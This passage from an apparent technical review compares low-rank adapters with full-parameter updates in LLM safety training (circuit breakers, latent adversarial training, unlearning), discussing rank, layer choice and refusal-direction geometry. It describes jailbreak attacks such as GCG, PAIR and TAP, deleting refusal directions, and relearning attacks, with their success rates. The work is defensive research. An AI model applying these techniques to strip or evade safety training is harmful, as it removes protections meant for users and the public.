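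LATPC places its adapters even more sparsely, in layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama-3-8B, the same layers that targeted LAT perturbs. If Yi and colleagues also perturbed the outputs of those four layers, the arrangement is awkward, because the adapter in layer 8 would come before every perturbation and no adapter would come after the perturbation at layer 30.

Rank-64 adapters in four layers have as many parameters as rank-8 adapters in all 32. In Gu and colleagues' rank sweep, rank 8 gave the weakest protection of the five ranks they tried, so it would be useful to know whether concentrating the same number of parameters in four layers protects better. We can't tell from the comparison between LATPC and ReFAT, because most of LATPC's advantage on Llama under the adaptive attack came from its calibration step.

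### Where the variable-rank rule allocates parameters

The most detailed evidence about both modules and layers comes from the rule that Gu and colleagues used to give each matrix its own rank. At a share of 10%, it allowed ranks between 2 and 128 and allocated them unevenly in two ways:

- MLP matrices received much higher ranks than attention matrices.
- Matrices in the early layers received higher ranks than those in the middle and late layers.

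The resulting 190 MB adapter has an average rank of about 38, weighted by the size of the matrices.

Gu and colleagues concluded that the MLP matrices hold a higher density of safety-critical information, spread across more singular vectors, and noted that Wei and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024. But a high rank under this rule shows only that the information is spread out, not that there is more of it.

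The reason is that the rule measures each matrix against its own total. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular vectors with a score of 0.5 each. Their total is 50, so the rule keeps vectors until their sum passes 5, which takes 11 vectors, and rounds up to rank 16. If every score were 0.05, the total would be 5 and the threshold 0.5, and the rule would again choose 11 vectors and rank 16. The second matrix has a tenth of the safety score but gets the same rank. A third matrix with one vector scoring 5 and 99 scoring 0.01 would need only one vector. (Real scores can't exceed 1, but the argument doesn't depend on the scale.)

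The shapes of the matrices may explain part of the gap in rank between the attention and MLP matrices. The key and value projections have only 1,024 singular vectors each, while every other matrix has 4,096, so the rule has fewer candidates to spread the rank over. This doesn't explain why the query and output projections also received lower ranks than the MLP matrices.

The rule also scores the original weights, before any safety training. It compares the model's outputs on ordinary refusals and helpful replies, without any jailbreaks. A high score therefore shows where the original model handles the two kinds of text differently. Adversarial training may need to change other weights, such as those that cause the model to miss a disguised request.

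This matters most for the early layers. Yi and colleagues plotted the activations of harmful and harmless requests and found that the two groups were largely mixed in the early layers and separated only in later ones. This appears to conflict with a rule that gives the early layers the highest ranks. A possible explanation is that the rule uses the tokens of the replies. Refusals contain different words from helpful answers, and early layers may react to many of these differences without representing harm.

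Training with the uneven ranks tests this more directly, but the result was modest. If one erratic GCG result is excluded, the 190 MB adapter saved about 40% of the parameters. The larger versions are a weak test of allocation because a share of 30% brings the average rank to about 108 and leaves most of the parameters in matrices at or near the maximum rank of 128.

The circuit-breaker version also hardly tested an uneven allocation. The rule shrank that adapter by only 8%, so it must have assigned the full rank of 16 to most of the matrices.

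A stronger test would keep the total size the same but reverse the pattern, giving high ranks to the attention matrices and late layers and low ranks to the early MLP matrices. If the reversed adapter were equally robust, the rule's choice of matrices would not explain its savings.

### Tests of the perturbed layers

Researchers have compared several places to apply the attack. The choice of place affects how hard the training task is, but the comparisons don't show which weights should change in response.

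Sheshadri and colleagues tried different sets of layers for targeted LAT before settling on four evenly spaced ones, and they listed the choice of layers among the settings that influenced their results. They gave no success rates for the sets they rejected, so the size of the benefit is unknown. For a separate task, removing hidden triggers that make a model behave harmfully, they used layers 4, 12, 20 and 28.

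Even spacing was not best for every objective. RMU, a method for removing dangerous knowledge, pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a random vector. Combining it with LAT worked best when the perturbations were applied to the activations immediately before that layer.

The gradient argument helps explain why the choice is limited there. A perturbation above the loss layer can't affect the loss, so it has no effect on training. A perturbation immediately below the loss layer does affect the loss, but leaves only one layer of weights that can adapt to it. The success of this placement suggests that a method doesn't always need many layers between the attack and the loss. An attack further down leaves more layers that can adapt, but it can also damage the activations those layers use.

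Yu and colleagues compared four layer ranges for ReFAT, removing the refusal feature from all layers or from the last 75%, 50% or 25%. Training was often most stable with the last 75% or 50%, and they chose 75% for their main experiments.

This was a small search for good settings, not a full ablation. They used 40 AdvBench requests and did not publish attack success rates for each range. With 40 requests and a success rate near 10%, the difference between two models has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the search could have missed a fairly large effect on robustness. The stability finding fits another of their results. Real jailbreaks caused activation changes that aligned with the refusal feature in most layers but not the earliest ones, so removing the feature in those early layers may disturb the model without imitating an attack.

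Yi and colleagues compared positions within a layer. They removed refusal features from the layer's input, its attention block's output, its MLP block's output or the whole layer's output, and measured how often the model then answered harmful requests.

| Position of the attack | HarmBench | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer input | 34.1% | 15.9% | 25.0% |
| Attention output | 6.8% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
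| MLP output | 8.0% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Layer output | 38.6% | 21.6% | 31.8% |

The attack was much stronger at the input or output of a whole layer. A likely reason is that the attention and MLP blocks each only add to the residual stream, so changing what one block adds does not change what earlier layers have already added.

The difference between the layer's input and its output is less certain. All twelve percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 88, which suggests 88 requests in each collection. The 4.5-point gap on HarmBench would then have a standard error of about 7 points.

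The two middle rows show that an attack on one block's output is weak. This is not evidence against attention or MLP adapters. An adapter in that block could still matter a great deal because its changes enter the residual stream and affect every later layer.

### Untested combinations of rank, modules and layers

The next table shows which combinations the main experiments covered. A dash means that none of them trained a model with that combination.

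| Adapted layers | Attention only | MLP only | All seven matrices | Modules not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | – | – | ReFAT at ranks 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 | – |
| 0 to 20 | – | – | RR at rank 16 | – |
| 14 to 16 | – | – | – | RR on images, rank not stated |
| 8, 16, 24 and 30 | – | – | – | LATPC at rank 64 |

In this group, the only test that varied one of the three choices while holding the other two fixed was of rank in ReFAT. The table's columns for separate attention and MLP adapters are empty, and no two rows use the same method, model and rank, so the table can't show whether one placement is better than another. The effect of the choice of loss layers in RR is also unclear, since the text and image versions used different loss layers on different models.

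A fair comparison of modules would have to match the number of adapter parameters, for example by testing attention adapters at rank 256 against MLP adapters at rank 128.

Rank-128 adapters in eight layers have as many parameters as rank-32 adapters in all 32, so a researcher could test placement at a fixed parameter count by comparing early, late and evenly spaced groups of eight layers with a uniform adapter. For ReFAT, the gradient argument suggests first trying a placement without adapters below the first perturbed layer. If robustness and utility stayed the same, a quarter of the trained parameters would be unnecessary.

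## Do full-parameter updates reach greater robustness than adapters?

The closest comparisons don't show that full-parameter updates make a model harder to jailbreak. They come from refusal training and from unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, and none included jailbreak tests. In refusal training, adapters made models about as safe as full-parameter updates did and preserved more of their reasoning ability, although the researchers didn't tune the two separately. Circuit breakers, which use adapters, did much better than R2D2, an older defence that may update every weight, but the two methods differ in much more than which weights they update.

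### The stated reason for LoRA in circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues chose LoRA over training the weights directly for "greater stability and improved retention performance". Stability and retention concern how smoothly training runs and how useful the model remains, not how well it resists attacks. Their paper gives no figures for either benefit, and none of its ablations includes a full-parameter version.

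The ablations suggest that LoRA doesn't guarantee stability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training failed when the target was a fixed random direction, and also when it was a new random direction at each step with entries centred on zero. Zou and colleagues describe representation rerouting (RR) as a LoRA method, so both failures presumably happened with adapters.

Better retention can also mean less robustness. On Mistral-7B, the fixed-direction loss did converge, and its attack success rate (ASR) averaged 2.8% over six attacks, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss. But the model scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, compared with 7.5 under the cosine loss. Zou and colleagues preferred the cosine loss because it balanced robustness and retention better.

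A full-parameter update could make the same kind of trade, leaving the model with less ability but fewer harmful answers. A developer who chose LoRA because it retains more ability would then never see the lower ASR. That reason for choosing LoRA therefore doesn't show whether a full-parameter update is more, less or equally robust. Finding out would require comparing the two methods at equal utility.

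### R2D2 against circuit breakers

R2D2 uses GCG to generate adversarial suffixes during training and teaches the model to refuse requests that contain them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran R2D2 on eight GPUs and every other method on one, which is consistent with R2D2 using full-parameter updates. At 16 bytes per weight, a full-parameter update of Llama-2-7B needs more than 100 GB of memory, which is too much for one 80 GB card but fits on eight. However, the GCG search also runs faster on more cards, so the use of eight GPUs doesn't prove that R2D2 updates every weight.

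Even if it does, its results don't isolate the effect of adapters. The table gives Zou and colleagues' figures for Mistral-7B. The mean covers unattacked requests and nine attacks. They drew 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real user requests.

| Measure | Original model | R2D2 | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| ASR under GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
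| ASR after translation into other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| ASR under TAP prompts written for other models | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| ASR when the attacker writes the reply's opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| ASR under an attack on the input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| Harmless WildChat requests refused | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% |

R2D2 resisted GCG slightly better than RR did but was far weaker against TAP. This fits their objectives, since R2D2 trains the model to refuse under one kind of attack, while RR changes the activations on harmful text whatever the prompt. A limit on rank would not explain why R2D2 did best against the attack used in its training and poorly against most others. If R2D2 does update every weight, doing so didn't help it generalise to other attacks.

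The two models also appear to have started from different weights. RR began with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, whereas Zou and colleagues note that the R2D2 model has had only supervised fine-tuning. The R2D2 model scored 61.3 on MMLU, above the 59.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it scored only 45.5, compared with 66.8 for the Instruct model. Training a model to refuse is unlikely to add general knowledge, so a different starting point is the more plausible explanation. The gap in MT-Bench scores therefore isn't a clean measure of how much R2D2 training lowers them.

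The training data probably contributed to the gap in refusals. RR's retain set included XSTest, so the model was trained directly to answer harmless requests that look dangerous.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared R2D2 with latent adversarial training (LAT) under better-controlled conditions. Both methods started from Llama-2-7B-chat and built on the same refusal training. R2D2 required 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while LAT combined with embedding attacks required 9 times as many. The gap between the two in GPU hours was much smaller, a factor of about 36, presumably because GCG can test many candidate suffixes in parallel.

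Nearly all of that computation goes into the search for attacks, while LoRA's saving of about a third applies only to the passes that update the weights. If those passes account for about one of R2D2's 6,558 units, switching to adapters would cut its total by about 0.005%. The two methods therefore differ in computation because one searches over tokens and the other perturbs activations. This difference in attack method could also explain any difference in robustness.

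### Latent adversarial training with both forms of update

LAT has at least worked with both forms of update. In unlearning experiments on Zephyr-7B-Beta, Sheshadri and colleagues added it to two methods for removing dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge: RMU, and gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. One method used rank-64 adapters and the other used full-rank training.

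To test whether the knowledge was gone, the finished model was trained again on two examples of the unwanted text, with the same pair repeated up to 20 times. The table gives the highest accuracy the model regained on multiple-choice questions. Before any unlearning, the model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cybersecurity.

| Unlearning method | Biology, without LAT | Biology, with LAT | Cybersecurity, without LAT | Cybersecurity, with LAT |
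|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 55.4% | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 50.3% | 43.0% | 35.0% | 31.0% |

LAT reduced the regained accuracy in all four cases. On biology the reduction was 7.6 points with gradient ascent and 7.3 with RMU, so there is no sign that LAT needs a particular form of update. But the results are too noisy to rule out a moderate difference between the two, because the reductions are only about 1.9 and 0.8 times their own standard errors, based on the published standard errors over three seeds.

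RMU left less knowledge to recover than gradient ascent, but this comparison doesn't show whether rank made a difference, because the two methods also used different losses and trained different parts of the network.

### Refusal training of reasoning models

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) compared LoRA with full-parameter updates under the same objective. They studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Earlier researchers had found that refusal training makes these models safer but worse at reasoning, a loss they called the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman asked whether LoRA could avoid it.

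The experiments used three open-weight DeepSeek models, two built on Qwen (7B and 14B) and one built on Llama (8B). The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, each preceded by a one-sentence thought that the question should not be answered. One set of runs updated every weight, while the other trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices only. On an 8B Llama model, such adapters have about 1.8 million parameters, roughly 1/190 as many as ReFAT's rank-128 adapters.

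They measured safety on 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and on BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm, and used a language model as the judge. They tested reasoning on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (science questions), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming problems). They saved and tested the model after every pass through the training data.

Both forms of update made the models much safer, to about the same degree. The full-parameter update lowered reasoning accuracy, while LoRA left it close to that of the original model. This pattern held for all three models and on both safety tests, though Xue and Mirzasoleiman present the scores in plots rather than tables. With LoRA, the 14B model lost a little accuracy on the programming problems and the 8B model lost a little on AIME, while the 7B model slightly improved.

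The two forms of update didn't train under equal conditions. The batch sizes below assume that the software updated the weights after every batch.

| Setting | Full-parameter update | Rank-1 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | All | MLP adapters |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 10 |
| Batch size, 7B and 8B models | 8 | 4 |
| Batch size, 14B model | 8 | 8 |
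| Saved models to choose from | 5 | 10 |

The shared learning rate is the most serious problem. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so at least one method was probably far from its best setting. If 0.00005 was too high for the full-parameter update, that would explain why the model learned to refuse quickly and damaged its other abilities in the process. Saving a model after every pass helps a little because it captures the early stages of training, but it can't replace a run at a lower rate. LoRA also had twice as many saved models, which gave it more chances to reach a good combination of scores.

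The training data may also have exaggerated the gap. It contained no harmless requests, so the loss did not penalize a model for refusing everything. The full-parameter models do seem to have refused too much. The standard software for the programming tests begins each reply with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it made the full-parameter model write code when it would often have refused. Some of that model's lost accuracy therefore came from refusing to answer rather than from lost ability.

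Circuit breakers, LAT and ReFAT also train on harmless text (retain data), which directly penalises loss of utility. Restricting the update to an adapter might then add much less protection, because the retain data already prevents some of that loss. It is therefore unclear whether a full-parameter update with a good retain set would lose more utility than an adapter.

### Differences between the trained weights

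Xue and Mirzasoleiman also examined how the full-parameter update had changed the 14B model's weights. They computed the stable rank of the change in each matrix, which is

$$\text{stable rank}(\Delta W)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where σ_i are the singular values of the change and σ₁ is the largest. A change with one nonzero singular value has a stable rank of 1, and a change with 50 equal singular values has a stable rank of 50. For most layers the result was between 40 and 100. The full-parameter update had therefore spread its changes over dozens of directions, although a rank-1 adapter made the model about as safe.

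They next measured how much each update overlapped with the strongest directions of the original weights, using rank-4 adapters on both attention and MLP matrices. The adapters overlapped less in most types of matrix, though the difference was sometimes small. Less overlap would fit with the adapters doing less damage to existing abilities.

They also took a trained rank-4 adapter and deleted the parts along the top 64 singular directions of the original weights. This made the model less safe, so they scaled up what remained by up to 25%. The best model was safer than any ordinary adapter and more accurate on AIME and GPQA. On programming problems, the method did slightly better on MBPP and slightly worse on HumanEval. The gains were too inconsistent to show that overlap with those directions causes the loss of reasoning, but the need for rescaling is another sign that safety depends on the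 size of the update as well as its directions.

### Rank, modules and layers in the reasoning models

The ablations compared the trade-off between safety and reasoning on the 14B model, using ten saved models per configuration. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Its lead over higher ranks was clearest on AIME, but AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. It is safer to conclude only that higher ranks brought no visible benefit.

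Among the modules, adapting the MLP matrices alone worked about as well as adapting the attention matrices too. The researchers then tried each MLP matrix by itself at rank 1:

- **Up projection:** about as good as adapting all three MLP matrices, and better on the two programming tests.
- **Gate projection:** worse than the up projection.
- **Down projection:** noticeably worse.

This comparison is fair in parameter count, because the three matrices have the same pair of dimensions and adapters of equal rank are therefore the same size. Xue and Mirzasoleiman don't know why the up projection did best, and they didn't test the attention matrices alone.

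One test of adapter placement used rank-1 adapters on the up projections of 16 of the model's 48 layers. Adapting layers 17 to 32 worked about as well as adapting all 48 on AIME and GPQA, and only slightly worse on the programming tests. Adapting layers 5 to 20 or layers 25 to 40 gave a clearly worse trade-off, even though both groups overlap with layers 17 to 32. This result conflicts with the variable-rank rule of Gu and colleagues, which gave its highest ranks to the early layers. But that rule measured how widely a distinction was spread through the original weights, whereas this test measured results after training.

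### From direct requests to optimised attacks

Rank 1 succeeded on a different kind of test from the ReFAT rank sweep, in which robustness kept improving up to rank 128, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. StrongREJECT as used here contains plain harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks because they considered that defending against them usually takes more than refusal training. In the ReFAT sweep, a higher rank helped far more against GCG than against unattacked requests, so a low rank can be enough for direct requests and still fall short under attack.

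In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, plain refusal training reduced the success rate of direct requests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 8.6% to zero, but the PAIR attack succeeded more often than before. Two models with the same StrongREJECT score could therefore differ greatly in how easily an attacker can jailbreak them.

Adversarial training also gives the update a harder task. The harmful requests in refusal training stay the same, so a small change that makes the model refuse them is enough, whereas the attack in LAT adapts to each change in the weights. A rank-1 update that strengthened a single refusal signal might make the model refuse every direct request but fail once the attack removed that signal.

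The type of model may also matter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the refusal training on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and measured its utility on three language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. They attribute this to the abilities the model had to preserve, which they consider simpler than reasoning. LAT, ReFAT and circuit breakers mostly train ordinary chat models, so this negative result is arguably closer to adversarial safety training than the positive ones.

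That result comes from only one small model, though. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found the reverse on two larger chat models, where only the LoRA versions kept their general knowledge. The difference could come from model size or training settings, and neither study can separate the effect of the update type from the effect of how well each version was tuned.

### Unlearning under both forms of update

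In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why models recover supposedly forgotten knowledge so quickly when trained again on related text. They repeated one analysis under full fine-tuning and under LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64.

Two of the four losses they used were gradient ascent and RMU. The third, NPO, treats the unwanted text as a reply that the model should prefer less than it used to. The fourth, MLP Breaking, closely resembles RR. If h₀ is the original output of an MLP block on the unwanted text and h is its current output, the loss is

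$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{h\cdot h_0}{\lVert h_0\rVert^2}\right)$$

Unlike RR's loss, it divides only by the original vector's length, so the model can also reduce it by shrinking its output.

Xiao and colleagues looked at the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on text about cybersecurity. They split these activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The first few components, which they call dominant, contain most of the variation. For each one they calculated how much of the total change from unlearning lay along it, and then how much of that change a relearning attack reversed:

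$$\text{recovery}_k=\frac{(h_{\text{unlearned}}-h_{\text{relearned}})\cdot v_k}{(h_{\text{unlearned}}-h_{\text{original}})\cdot v_k}$$

Here v_k is the direction of component k. If the activation along one component was 10 originally, 2 after unlearning and 9 after relearning, the recovery is (2 − 9)/(2 − 10), or 87.5%. A recovery of 100% means the attack completely undid the change.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning reversed those changes most fully, often by more than 90%. This held for all four losses, under full fine-tuning and at every LoRA rank. Full fine-tuning therefore didn't move the changes to directions that were harder to reverse.

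This is good evidence that the two forms of update share a weakness, but it doesn't show that they are equally robust, because both measures are proportions. If one update changed the activations twice as much as another along every component, the shares of the change would be identical, and the recovery could be too. Xiao and colleagues plot these proportions for each form of update, but they report regained accuracy for each training method, not for each form of update.

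Those accuracies show how fully a model can recover unlearned knowledge. The attacker retrained on 80% of the material the model had unlearned, and the researchers tested the model on questions about the remaining 20%. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions, and guessing would give about 25%.

| Training method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | MMLU |
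|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 61.3 |
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% | 60.6 |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7 |

Relearning restored almost all the lost accuracy with each of the four basic losses. The methods in the last two rows also restrict the directions that training can use. CIR removes dominant components from the weight updates, and MCU, which Xiao and colleagues introduced, removes them from the activations before the loss is computed.

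These restrictions provide some evidence against the argument that more freedom should make an update more robust. CIR gave training fewer directions to work with, yet the model regained about 19 points less accuracy and kept more general knowledge. The choice of directions also seems to matter more than their number. When the researchers added a step to remove 32 random directions, the relearned accuracy was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. Removing the dominant directions instead lowered it to 31.6%. The held-out fifth of the cybersecurity set contains only about 41 questions, so a 6-point gap is weak evidence on its own, but removing the dominant directions also worked best on the biology questions.

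None of this is an argument for low rank. CIR and MCU exclude a few directions and leave thousands available, while a rank-16 adapter allows at most 16 for each matrix. An ordinary adapter can also use those 16 for the dominant components, and the LoRA results suggest that it does.

Relearning is also a different threat from a jailbreak, because the attacker retrains the weights after the developer has finished, so a model that resists one may not resist the other. Xiao and colleagues tested an attacker who trained the model specifically to restore its original activations. The attack raised accuracy from 25.2% to 58.6% after gradient ascent, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% after the strongest combination. They didn't test jailbreaks, which they list as future work.

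### How much room is left for a full-parameter update

In the reasoning study, adapters and full-parameter updates reached similar safety, but adapters preserved more utility. That difference can affect robustness, because a developer may limit the utility damage from a full-parameter update by stopping training earlier or putting more weight on harmless text, and either choice may leave the model easier to attack. At equal utility, the adapters in that study would probably have been safer. The same could hold in adversarial training, but only if the full-parameter update still did more damage with a suitable learning rate and a proper retain set.

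With circuit breakers, full-parameter updates could improve utility only slightly, because RR with adapters barely lowers the capability scores. A full-parameter version would therefore be worthwhile only if it lowered the ASR, which already averaged 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even if it halved that rate for a particular attack, a researcher would need about 1,200 requests per model to detect the difference reliably, before allowing for variation between training runs.

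Mistral-7B would be a better model for this comparison because some attacks still succeed against its RR version. PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests, and TAP prompts written for other models succeeded on 17.5%. If a full-parameter update brought PAIR's rate down to 13%, the 240 requests in HarmBench's test set would be just enough to detect the difference, again ignoring variation between runs.

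## Why might a low-rank update be enough, or fall short?

Without a matched comparison, we can still use theory to predict what it might show. In the simplest linear case, a low-rank adapter can do everything a full-parameter update can, because the requirement to leave harmless text unchanged already limits the update to a low rank. Real models differ from this case in several ways, some of which favour a higher rank. Experiments on backdoors and poisoned training data offer further clues, but those threats differ from jailbreaks.

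### The simplest case for a low rank

Take one linear layer with weight matrix W and d inputs. Suppose its inputs on harmless text fill a subspace R of dimension d − k, and the developer requires the layer's output on all of them to stay the same. The update ΔW must then satisfy

$$\Delta W\,x=0\quad\text{for every }x\in R$$

The inputs that a matrix maps to zero form its null space, and the matrix's rank is d minus the dimension of that space. Since the null space of ΔW contains R,

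$$\operatorname{rank}(\Delta W)=d-\dim\operatorname{null}(\Delta W)\le d-(d-k)=k$$

This limit applies to full-parameter updates too. An adapter of rank k can represent every update that meets the requirement, so training the weights directly adds nothing to what the layer can learn.

For an example with k = 2, let the layer have four inputs and let W be the identity matrix, which copies its input. Harmless text uses only the first two coordinates. The developer wants to erase the third coordinate and move the fourth into the first. The update is

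$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&-1&0\\0&0&0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\\-1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The harmless input (5, 2, 0, 0) still gives (5, 2, 0, 0), while the harmful input (5, 2, 3, 1) now gives (6, 2, 0, 0). In a layer with 4,096 inputs, rank 2 would also be enough if harmless text filled the other 4,094 dimensions.

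The output can limit the rank as well. If all the useful changes lie along m output directions, the update has rank at most m, however many input directions it responds to.

### Where the argument breaks down

Harmful and harmless activations overlap. If harmless text has some component in every direction, then k is zero and only an update of zero meets the requirement exactly, so the developer has to accept some change on harmless text. In the example, a harmless question about poisons might have a third coordinate of 2, which the update would also erase. The best compromise may involve many directions, each with its own balance of benefit and damage, and a low-rank adapter would leave out the weaker ones.

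If an attack changes the harmful input from (5, 2, 3, 1) to (5, 2, 0, 0), the update does nothing. A full-parameter update under the same requirement would also fail, because this input is now identical to a harmless one. Rank can matter when an attack moves activations in a direction that harmless text doesn't use. Suppose the layer has a fifth input, unused in training, and the attack produces (5, 2, 0, 0, 4). A rank-2 adapter can respond to the fifth input by sending its signal to one of the two output directions it already changes. But erasing the fifth coordinate while keeping the two original changes would take rank 3. Defending against an attacker who can reach many new directions may therefore require a higher rank, but only if the right responses need different changes to the output.

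Nonlinear layers cause a different problem. Suppose one coordinate indicates a request for instructions and another indicates explosives. Either is harmless alone, but the two together are harmful. If the update leaves both harmless inputs unchanged, linearity gives

$$\Delta W\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\Delta W\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\Delta W\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=0$$

No linear update of any rank can respond to the combination alone. A nonlinear unit can, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is zero for each harmless input and one for the harmful input. An update to the weights that feed such a unit can change the unit's input on harmless text without changing its output. The update to a single matrix in a real network therefore doesn't have to satisfy ΔWx = 0 for harmless x, and the limit of k no longer follows.

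### How many directions does refusal use?

The single-direction finding behind ReFAT comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024). Deleting the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested whether more directions would give better control. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from 200 pairs of prompts. One dimension was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and extra dimensions added little.

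When the model was instructed to refuse everything, however, deleting even five dimensions didn't reliably stop the refusals without making the replies incoherent. Jailbreaks mainly concern the first kind of refusal, so the one-dimensional result is more relevant, although each test used only 50 prompts.

One direction can be enough to switch refusal off even if other directions would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions generally control refusal. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of some perpendicular directions, where no weight is negative.

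Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where deleting one barely changed how strongly the others appeared in the activations at any layer, and they found several. In Gemma-2-2B, the attack success rate rose as they deleted more of these directions together, and once they deleted four, it exceeded the rate from deleting the usual single direction.

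Attackers can reach at least one of these directions with text. When the researchers trained GCG suffixes to suppress it, the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. The search explicitly rewarded that suppression, so the result doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks use the same direction. It does show why a defender may have to protect all of the directions, since an attacker needs only one that works.

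A low-rank update might be enough to make a model refuse, but not to make it refuse selectively. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate refusal directions for 11 categories of request, typically at angles of 53 to 66 degrees to each other, but adding any one of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations spread over substantially more components when a model refuses unnecessarily than when it refuses harmful requests.

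LAT can change this geometry. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, trained adapters on Llama-2-7B-chat with untargeted attacks on either the embeddings or the layer 4 activations. They measured the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless instructions in each of 100 pairs, and split the differences into singular components. They then deleted each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

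| Model | Variance in first component | Variance in second component | Refusals after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

After LAT, two components held about 74% of the variance, which loosely resembles the case of k = 2. But the other 26% could still matter to an attacker, and a component's share of the variance doesn't measure its effect on refusal. The concentration also didn't make refusal harder to remove. After the deletion, the LAT model refused 3.5 points less often than the original, a difference within sampling error.

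### From activation directions to weight changes

Xue and Mirzasoleiman cited the small number of safety directions as a reason to expect a small, low-rank change to be enough. *SaLoRA* (2025) presents a method for preserving safety while a model learns other tasks. The method relies on a similar assumption, treating the most important safety regions of the weights as a low-rank space and keeping new updates perpendicular to it.

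A low-rank update works well for removing refusal. If r̂ is the unit vector of the refusal direction, subtracting the rank-one matrix r̂(r̂ᵀW) from a weight matrix W stops W from writing along that direction. Building a refusal that survives attacks is harder, because the model must still recognise the harmful request. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction while the harmfulness signal remained. A rank-one update r̂aᵀ could in principle detect that signal along a direction a and restore the refusal, but the two signals appear at different tokens, so the attention blocks would have to carry the information between them.

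Several kinds of harmful request don't necessarily require a higher rank. If they produce signals along a₁, a₂ and a₃, then

$$\hat r a_1^{\top}+\hat r a_2^{\top}+\hat r a_3^{\top}=\hat r(a_1+a_2+a_3)^{\top}$$

which still has rank one. A higher rank becomes necessary when different requests need different changes to the output, or when one fixed sum of signals can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

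Circuit breakers may have worked well at rank 16 because RR can also work with one output direction. Suppose an update adds the same vector to every harmful activation, and this vector is perpendicular to the original activation and ten times as long. The cosine similarity between the original and updated activations then falls from 1 to 1/√101, or about 0.1. Zou and colleagues observed large activation norms after RR, which is consistent with this mechanism but doesn't prove it.

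The rank of a finished update doesn't reliably indicate the rank the task needs. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* tested ordinary safety training with adapters of rank 4 to 20 and found that each used every available direction. Yet rank had only a slight effect on safety, and very high ranks weakened the improvement. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's full-parameter update showed a similar mismatch.

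### The capacity argument

The usual argument for a larger update comes from image classification. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues found that robust training needs larger networks than ordinary training. Small networks that could learn to recognise handwritten digits with ordinary training failed to learn useful classifiers when trained on strong attacks. A robust classifier must be correct throughout a region around each image, which can require a more complicated boundary between classes.

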